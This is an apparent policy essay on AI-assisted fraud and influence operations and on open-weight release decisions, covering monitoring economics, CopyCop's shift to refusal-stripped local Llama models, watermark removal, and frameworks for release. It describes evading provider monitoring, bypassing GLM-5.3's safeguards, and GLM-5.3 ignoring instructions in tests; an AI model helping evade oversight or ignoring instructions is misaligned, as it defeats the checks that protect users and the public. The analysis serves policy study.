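To profit from a convincing message, a scammer has to reach someone who can be persuaded to pay and then get the payment through. Models help with the first step. Heiding and colleagues' tool found accurate and useful public information on 88% of its targets. But reaching large numbers of people takes other resources, such as advertising, phone numbers and social media accounts. Gressel and colleagues report that gangs often set up profiles with bought identities costing $70 to $100 each. OpenAI compared the cases it had disrupted and concluded that the way a scam reached its targets played a significant role in its success, regardless of how much the scammers used AI. Targeted advertisements seem to have brought the fake dating agency much of its business.

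Other companies can intervene in a scam whether its messages came from ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a person. An advertising platform can check who is paying for an advertisement, and WhatsApp can remove a fake investment group. WhatsApp removed groups belonging to one Cambodian operation, but the operators told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. A removal may therefore not convince people who already trust the scammer that the group was fraudulent.

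Moving the money is harder to hand over to a model. Gressel and colleagues found that gangs left the final stage to their most skilled staff, who respond to a victim's doubts, run the fake investment site and launder the money. The site is cheap, as one trafficking survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200, but laundering takes a network of accounts and people. The researchers cite an estimate that criminals moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams in four years, so the large gangs evidently have such networks, while a newcomer with a good language model does not.

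The number of victims a gang's skilled staff can handle may also limit how much it gains from automation. If its senior staff can deal with 50 victims a month and its workers already bring them 50, a model that doubles the number of conversations won't double the number of people robbed. But it would let the gang choose the 50 with the most money, so losses could still rise.

Banks can see who is paying whom and how much, which an AI provider can't. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment. Like the screening of synthetic DNA orders, this kind of check works whichever model the criminal used.

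Banks can't stop every kind of payment. The dating agency took bank transfers and digital wallets, but a fake law firm in the same OpenAI report promised to recover fraud victims' money and told them to pay in cryptocurrency. A bank may be able to question a customer who buys cryptocurrency, but it can't control where the customer sends it afterwards.

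## Influence operations

An influence operation doesn't need its targets to pay anyone, so banks can't stop it at the payment, as they sometimes can with fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they want. The definition covers a government that runs fake local newspapers abroad, but not a politician who misleads voters under her own name.

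People running an influence operation have to produce content, get it in front of an audience and change what that audience thinks or does. Language models clearly help them produce content. But if they can't find an audience, a free and unmonitored model may save them money without adding much harm.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compares three ways to produce short social media posts: paying people to write them, using a closed model whose provider looks for misuse, and using a downloaded model. With either model, a person reviews each draft before posting it. The calculation uses these quantities:

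| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | A writer's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| α | How many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
| P | Cost to the operator of each detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages | $6.84 |

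The wages and writing speeds come from news reports about Russian operations, and α comes from studies of programmers. P is Musser's own guess at the time someone needs to open a new account after a ban. Two more quantities describe the model and its provider. The share of drafts that are usable is p (unrelated to p_o and p_c in the gap formula), and λ is the chance that the provider detects the misuse from any one draft. The cost of each usable post is then:

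- written by hand: w/L
- with a downloaded model: (w/(αL) + IC)/p
- with a monitored closed model: (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)/p

With every quantity in the table at its midpoint, a campaign of 10 million handwritten posts costs 36.5 cents a post, or $3.65 million. Each draft from a model costs about 7.1 cents to generate and review. If 75% of the drafts are usable, a usable post costs 9.4 cents and the campaign costs $0.94 million, which saves $2.7 million. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and got an average saving of $3 million, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

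Monitoring reduces that saving. The campaign needs about 13.3 million drafts, so a detection rate of 0.1% leads to about 13,300 bans and costs the operator $91,000. A rate of 1% costs $912,000. At about 3%, the bans cancel the whole saving, and using the model is no cheaper than paying writers.

Now suppose there is also an open model that produces usable drafts 70% of the time. The campaign would cost $1.01 million with that model, $67,000 more than with an unmonitored closed model. Once the closed provider's detection rate passes about 0.07%, the open model is cheaper, so the operator switches and further improvements in detection cost him nothing. The open model therefore reduces the most that monitoring can add to his costs from $2.7 million to $67,000.

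Musser's summary gives $740,000 for this maximum, which doesn't fit the paper's equations. The equations give about $96,000 when averaged over the ranges in the table, if the closed model's rate is 75%. Elsewhere, the paper puts the maximum below $250,000 for an open model that is only 90% as reliable as the closed one. All these figures are far below what monitoring could cost an operator without access to an open model.

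Monitoring therefore raises costs most when open models are too poor to use. Musser found that, on average, a model had to produce usable drafts about 25% of the time to be cheaper than writing by hand. The cost of setting up an open model also protects against small campaigns. If $600 of fine-tuning could make an open model match a closed one whose monitoring detects 0.1% of drafts, the open model would pay off after roughly 130,000 posts.

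The prices and model quality in this analysis are out of date. Musser used the 2023 price of GPT-4 and counted a model as good if 75% of its output was usable. Open models are now much better, and as their rate of usable output approaches that of closed models, the maximum cost that monitoring can impose on operators falls towards zero. Operators may also stop reviewing drafts. Even at Musser's midpoint price of a cent per draft, 10 million unreviewed posts would cost only $100,000.

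The comparison leaves out the cost of running fake accounts, which Musser notes can exceed the cost of writing. It also assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest method, although Musser suspects that many settle for whatever is easy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) supports that suspicion. It describes people in China who hid their location to use ChatGPT, which isn't available there, and had it write posts against American data centres and technology policy, even though they could have used Chinese open models. Monitoring may therefore stop more people than the comparison implies, because some won't switch to open models.

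### CopyCop's move to local models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, appears to have made the switch. The security company Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identified 12 of its sites, which had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting an older site, DCWeekly. Many were articles from real outlets, such as Fox News and Al Jazeera, that a language model had translated or rewritten with a political slant. The operators sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text. Recorded Future concluded from these and other traces that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models.

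Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the CopyCop network was probably using versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models, with the refusals removed, on its own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers. The evidence is indirect but consistent. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, had spoken of using an "uncensored" Llama model, and during a television interview his screen showed a program that used software for running models locally.

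CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. But Recorded Future found its tactics "broadly unchanged" and counted the local models among several marginal improvements. The network still invented local news outlets, made fake videos of supposed whistleblowers, and relied on pro-Russian influencers to spread its stories.

Readers don't seem to come for the mass-produced articles. In 2024 the network got significant engagement from a smaller number of stories that people had written for particular targets. One falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles, and a single social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. Of the 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future found in 2025, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished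 rewritten news. The rewritten articles seem to serve mainly to make a site look like a real newspaper when a fabricated story appears on it.

Recorded Future reports that CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and had previously reached Five. Researchers often use this six-category scale to rate influence operations. Category One is activity on a single platform that doesn't spread, and Category Three is activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. The higher categories cover stories that mainstream media or prominent people repeat.

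We can't tell from this history how much open weights added. CopyCop gained state funding and new elections to target around the time it changed models, and researchers got better at finding its sites. There was no otherwise identical network that stayed with OpenAI to compare it with. Without Llama, Dougan might have opened new ChatGPT accounts, tried another closed service or hired writers.

A closed model seems to have already provided much of the benefit. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the site DCWeekly before and after it began using OpenAI's technology. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

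Local models may even have made CopyCop's articles worse. Recorded Future thinks that removing the refusals probably weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, and some articles included a stray chatbot message about the source text being unclear. But the articles from 2024 contained stray messages too, so the operators' carelessness explains at least some of these errors. With local models, however, no provider could cut off the operators' access or monitor their use.

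### Exposure, a protection that filters don't measure

Filters can do little to stop influence operations because, as OpenAI notes, requests to translate text or create a website are dual-use. But as with hacking and fraud, the provider can identify a malicious user from the account's history and then tell others.

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed an influence operation promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body in Israel. People very likely based in Russia had used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute, which listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT hadn't written the articles, so refusing to write propaganda would not have kept them off the site. OpenAI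 found the institute because the operators used ChatGPT to publicize it.

Exposing an operation also helps other companies act against it. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta used information from OpenAI to disrupt related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers on genuine research-hosting sites.

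OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a case that had even less to do with AI-written propaganda, in which a Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see it create campaign content. The centre had real employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of what the centre published seemed to be their own research. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest level of any it had disrupted. The group could have written its reports with a local model, and OpenAI would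 then have had no ChatGPT records to investigate.

The same disclosure covered an Iranian operation that invented seven Western journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real media outlets published. An editor has no obvious reason to suspect a foreign government when a freelancer sends in a well-written article, but a model provider does if it sees one customer writing as seven people.

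An AI company can uncover an influence operation through a user's requests even when refusing to help does little to stop it. For example, a Chinese operation came to light because someone had ChatGPT edit its status reports. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The refusal seems to have prevented little, but the reports revealed a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

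The protection rate b does not include this benefit, because it counts only people whom a service refuses, bans or deters. Exposure can reduce the harm from someone who got all the help he asked for, since platforms can remove his accounts and editors can stop taking his articles. Publishing the weights also gives up this chance to reduce harm through exposure.

It is unclear how much exposing an influence operation achieves. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI banned it and publicly described it in 2024. The operation used far fewer AI-generated images the second time, but it made more videos, partly with other companies' tools. The French agency VIGINUM also noticed the drop in images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The Burke Institute's website was still online and posting new material about a week after OpenAI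 exposed it. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works.

Other investigators can expose an operation that uses local models. Recorded Future traced CopyCop's sites through their shared servers and registration details, which don't depend on the model that wrote the articles. X suspended fake accounts in one of the Chinese campaigns independently of OpenAI's investigation. Open weights therefore hinder detection most when an operation leaves few other traces, such as a few invented journalists who email editors.

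### Why labels can't be enforced

Governments and companies often propose labelling AI-generated content so that readers and platforms can recognise it. A label can be a visible notice or information attached to a file. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. To watermark text, a provider can make the model slightly favour certain words, so that a program that knows the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage.

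Users of a downloaded model can run it without such marks, so its developer would have to build a watermark into the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove or get around this watermark by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it generates output. A law could require every developer to include a watermark, but an operator who intends to deceive people won't keep it.

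Musser saw some promise in research on "deep" watermarks, which would survive fine-tuning. These would be useful if they worked, because many operators would build on an existing open model rather than train their own. But the watermarks would also have to survive deliberate attempts to remove them, and they couldn't mark the output of models people had already downloaded.

Open weights also make labels on closed models' output less useful. An operator can have a closed model write an article and an open one reword it, which may destroy a watermark based on word choice. Readers can't assume that unlabelled text was written by a human, and they might trust it more if they expect AI text to carry a label. Labels can still help platforms identify AI content from people who don't try to hide its origin. Labels would have done little against the Burke Institute's website, which consisted largely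 of copied human work.

### Is the audience the bottleneck?

Most of the operations that OpenAI has exposed found few readers. The main X account of Stop News had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have been shared more than four times. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views. OpenAI rated the two Chinese campaigns against American technology Category One because most of their posts got little or no response. The Burke Institute operation did somewhat better, and its typical Telegram channels each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. These figures suggest that producing content is easier than finding an audience, although undetected operations may have done better.

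Experiments on persuasion usually remove the obstacle of getting people's attention, because the researchers pay people to read or talk. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed articles to 8,221 Americans and asked whether they agreed with the articles' main claims. Of those who read no article on the subject, 24% agreed, compared with 47% of those who read real foreign propaganda and 44% of those who read articles by GPT-3, an early closed model from OpenAI. A model from 2020 could nearly match the persuasiveness of existing propaganda when people read its articles. But the researchers measured agreement straight after reading, and few people give a stranger's post that much attention.

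Conversation may be more persuasive than a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Talking with a model changed views 41% to 52% more than reading a short message by the same model. Combining the most persuasive methods shifted views by about 16 points on average. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

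In the same experiments, further training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. It made a small version of Llama 3.1, which can run on a home computer, about as persuasive as GPT-4o. In the gap formula, this is a gain from customisation, the p_o − p_c term. An operator could get some of that gain without the weights, because one method generates several replies and uses a second model to choose the most persuasive. This would work with a closed service as long as the provider didn't notice. The more persuasive models also made more false claims, which a closed provider might want to prevent but a propagandist might not mind.

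These are large effects for political persuasion, but they depend on people agreeing to the conversation. If a chatbot talks to 1,000 people and shifts each by 10 points, the total shift is 10,000 points. A post that shifts each reader by only a tenth of a point would produce ten times that total if a million people read it. Fine-tuning can increase the shift per person, but the operator still has to find people willing to talk to the chatbot.

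Automated accounts might help with that by making a message look popular or starting conversations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando and colleagues simulated a social network on which some AI agents ran an influence campaign and others played ordinary users. When the campaign's agents knew which accounts were on their side, they amplified one another's posts and repeated the same messages. They coordinated almost as well as agents that discussed and voted on strategy. This suggests that one person could run a coordinated campaign that once needed a team. It doesn't show that the campaign would persuade real people, because the audience was simulated too.

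Real platforms also try to remove such accounts. OpenAI found that one Chinese team had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several platforms, and had written guidance on keeping its accounts from being detected. The team evidently expected it to be difficult to keep its accounts online. Open models could do this work without a provider watching. They could also give each account its own history and style, which would leave platforms fewer copied phrases to look for. If that kept many more accounts online, open weights would increase reach as well as output. So far, the public cases show operators trying to avoid removal, but not that open models have made them much better at it.

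## Making one release decision when the added risk differs by harm

A developer that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model publishes them for every use. It can't give them to people who want help with translation and keep them from people who want help with fraud or hacking. The developer therefore has to make one decision, even though the release may add a lot of risk for one harm and very little for another.

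A developer can add up the expected harms and compare the total with the benefits, or refuse to publish if any one harm passes a limit. It can also try to remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model.

### Adding up harms or limiting each one

The three hypothetical cases used to illustrate the formula can stand for three uses of one model. With 1,000 attempts at each harm, publishing the weights added 640 successes where the filters worked well, 18 where the information was public, and 40 where the provider couldn't recognise misuse. The example assumes that each success does one unit of damage in the first and last cases and much more in the public-information case. It also assumes that the second rule blocks a release if any one harm rises by more than 1,000 units. The benefits in the table are invented too.

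| Damage per success, public-information case | Largest single added harm | Total added harm | Benefit of publishing | Adding up | Limit of 1,000 per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18,000 | 18,680 | 25,000 | Publish | Refuse |
| 50 | 900 | 1,580 | 1,200 | Refuse | Publish |

In the first row, the benefits exceed the total harm, but one harm is 18 times the limit. In the second row, every harm is below the limit, but the total harm exceeds the benefits. Setting a limit on each harm is therefore not always more cautious than comparing total harm with benefits.

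Adding up the risks requires an estimate of every quantity in the formula for every harm, including how many people will try to cause it. It also requires a common unit for stolen savings, deaths and sexual images of teenagers. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, faced this problem in 2024. Its *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* raises the question of how to weigh the effects of open models on weapons, hacking and safety research against the spread of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but doesn't answer it.

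Setting a limit for each harm takes less information. Each limit can have its own unit, such as deaths or victims per year, and the developer only has to know whether a model exceeds it. But the decision depends on how someone divides the harms into categories. If the second row's two largest harms counted as one category, their total of 1,540 would block the release. Someone who wanted to publish could instead split a large harm into several small ones.

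Setting a limit for a harm can also protect people who would lose out if the developer only added up benefits and harms. In such a sum, enough small conveniences for programmers can outweigh the humiliation of any number of teenagers with fake nudes, even if those teenagers gain nothing from the model. A limit prevents this, but it leaves out the model's benefits unless whoever sets it takes them into account. A developer could set limits for the gravest harms and weigh the remaining harms against the benefits.

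Benefits need the same comparison as risks. If a programmer could do the same work through a closed service, that work isn't a benefit of publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues list benefits that do depend on openness, such as letting outsiders audit a model, supporting research that needs access to its internal workings, and keeping sensitive data on the user's premises. They also include spreading power beyond a few companies and countries, which is hard to quantify.

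### Removing the dangerous ability

Removing the dangerous ability could avoid the trade-off. Suppose the model, whether open or closed, gave no more help with the public-information harm than public sources do. Publishing it would then add only 680 units, from the other two harms, and both rules would allow release in both rows.

This works only if developers can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones and others can't easily restore it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" something have done worse. In one study that Tse and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the unlearning from leading methods. Researchers have also tried confining selected abilities to separate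 modules that a developer could withhold at release, but so far only in small models.

Some harmful abilities are easier to separate from a model's useful ones than others. An image model can do most of its work without having seen pornography, and few users need specialised knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Hacking skill is harder to separate. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as that training grew. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but the model's score at exploiting them also more than doubled, which Z.ai hadn't intended.

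For fraud and influence operations, there may be nothing to remove, because a model that can write a persuasive honest email can also write a dishonest one. Removal can rule out some harms, but the developer still has to weigh the rest when deciding whether to release the model.

### How small increases accumulate

The first two rules can fail over a series of releases if developers compare each new model only with the open models already available. If five releases in a row each add 900 units of one harm, none exceeds the limit of 1,000, but together they add 4,500. Researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly.

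Open models' hacking ability rose in steps over the summer of 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known flaws, Z.ai's model card gives 24.4% for GLM-5.2, released in June, and 32.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. CAISI also measured 32% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 followed in August with 54.4%, which was 22 points above the best open model a month earlier and 30 points above the best one in June. These scores don't measure harm, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters.

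Two developers can also each use this comparison to justify a release. In the hypothetical case with effective filters, publishing the model adds 640 successes if nothing similar is available. Once an equivalent model is public, fallback success rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and publishing a second model adds only 10. If both developers are about to publish, each can argue that its own release adds little risk because of the other's.

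The usual remedy is to set a limit on total risk before comparing a release with existing models. With a limit of 2,000 units, the third release in the series would fail, even though it adds no more risk than the first. Better defences would lower the total and allow more releases.

Critics reply that a developer protects almost nobody by withholding a model once another developer has published an equally capable one. The website traeai quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities.

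The reply is right about models that are truly equivalent, but it doesn't justify publishing the first model at a new level. Two models can also be equivalent overall but differ in the ability that matters. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied as the best open models on a general index of ability but were 22 points apart on ExploitBench.

A fixed limit shows when the total risk has become too high, and a comparison with existing models shows whether withholding a particular model would lower that risk. If withholding it wouldn't help, governments can still address the risk, for example by paying for faster software patching or requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders.

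A limit on total risk would also constrain closed models. In the hypothetical case of misuse that the provider can't recognise, the closed service allowed 560 successes and open weights allowed 600. A limit of 500 would rule out both, though publishing the weights added only 40. One country's limit also doesn't bind developers elsewhere, so models that its government had no power to stop could push the total above the limit.

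### The American decision to wait

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and be ready to act if the evidence justified it.

NTIA expected openness to increase both risks and benefits, but thought models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether open ones added more risk than benefit overall. Some of those it consulted wanted more preparation. Johns Hopkins University, for example, didn't ask for export controls on open models at that point, but thought the risks from those with biological capabilities were grave enough for the government to have them ready.

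Waiting was a reasonable choice in 2024, when few studies had measured added risk and open models couldn't carry out an attack on a company network. The case for waiting was based on the evidence at the time, so it doesn't settle what to do about the models of late 2026. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

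### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can delay releasing a whole model's weights because of one harm, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The company presented the model on 14 August 2026 mainly as a better programming model, but withheld the weights because of its hacking ability. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to finish its security assessments, strengthen the safeguards and reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

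Z.ai also argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers for defensive tools. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. By 6 September, its page showed 410,074 downloads and 37 compressed versions. The download count doesn't measure the number of users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. According to Cornelißen, running the model requires at least 217 GB, which rules out ordinary laptops, so many people will use it through a hosting company.

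The licence does little to control those companies. According to IT之家, it allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. A small host needs no review, and a criminal with a private copy can ignore the licence. Z.ai acknowledged in August that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model.

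Two weeks of extra work didn't produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, got past them in most of their tests. They concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by the security firm Irregular. That is also a problem for honest users, because they may give the model access to their own systems.

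The delay may still have helped if Z.ai's security partners used it to find and report flaws. But organisations typically take much longer than two weeks to fix flaws, even ones that attackers are already exploiting.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for deciding when to release weights. It applies only to models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the best available. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions:

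- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources, and including accidents.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

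The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once hospitals have better security. The framework has no formula for combining the dimensions and relies on an overall judgement.

The framework sets its thresholds at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed services, because a developer that releases weights gives up account checks and monitoring.

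Models then fall into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. For a yellow-zone model, the options include a staged release, downloads for approved users only, or a hosted service while the developer decides whether to release the weights. If a model crosses a "red line" in any area, it enters the red zone and the developer suspends the release. The framework therefore sets a limit for each of the gravest harms and has developers weigh risks and benefits below those limits.

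The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. None covers sexual imagery, although open image models have added more visible harm in that area than open language models have in biology. The framework is for general-purpose frontier models, so even a red line for sexual imagery would probably not apply to many of the specialised image generators that cause this harm.

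Under the framework, developers should also base how intensively they test a model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort, but as closed models improve, a level of ability that once required intensive testing can come to need only lighter checks. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can compound and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but they don't propose a fixed limit on the total.

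Z.ai helped write the framework and will have to apply its rules to itself. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release and says the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Completing an evaluation is a low standard, so the example would be more convincing if the framework said what result would have made Z.ai keep the weights private.

### Evidence, precaution and duties after release

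People who want evidence of added risk before any restriction, as Kapoor and colleagues do, point out that restrictions take models away from researchers, small companies and defenders, and that the harm they are meant to prevent might happen anyway. This position is strongest for frequent harms such as fraud, because governments can respond once they have evidence. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the first clear evidence might be an epidemic.

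The case for precaution is that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should publish advanced models. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on the risks in context, so the developer would have to justify publishing.

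Waiting can be worthwhile even when publishing at once looks beneficial on average. Suppose a developer sees a 90% chance that publishing would do 20 units of net good and a 10% chance that it would do 100 units of net harm. Publishing now would do 8 units of net good on average. If a delay reduces the 20-unit benefit to 18 but lets tests reveal which case is true, waiting raises the average to 16.2, because the developer publishes only if the model would do net good. If the tests reveal nothing and the developer publishes anyway, the average falls to 6.2.

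A delay for testing helps only if the results could change the decision or improve the safeguards. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, which suggests it didn't expect the tests to change its decision.

Precaution has two practical problems. No study can prove that a model adds no risk of a rare disaster, so strictly requiring developers to demonstrate safety could keep every capable model closed and leave a few companies in control of them. Withholding one model also protects people only until another developer releases a similar one.

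Others focus less on the decision to publish than on duties before and after it. Tse and colleagues report that China's cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and specify prohibited uses. They would also have hosting sites check who their users are and monitor use. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest open models have to test them and report serious incidents, and a company that significantly changes such a model can become responsible for a provider's duties.

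These duties can reduce harm from models that are already public, which a decision about the next release can't do. They work best where many casual users depend on a few sites, as with models of real people on Civitai. They work less well against people who keep private copies. Even on public sites, a model's use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. It is also legally unsettled who is responsible when one person alters a model and another does harm with it, so the developer, the hosting site and the person who removed the safeguards can each blame the others.
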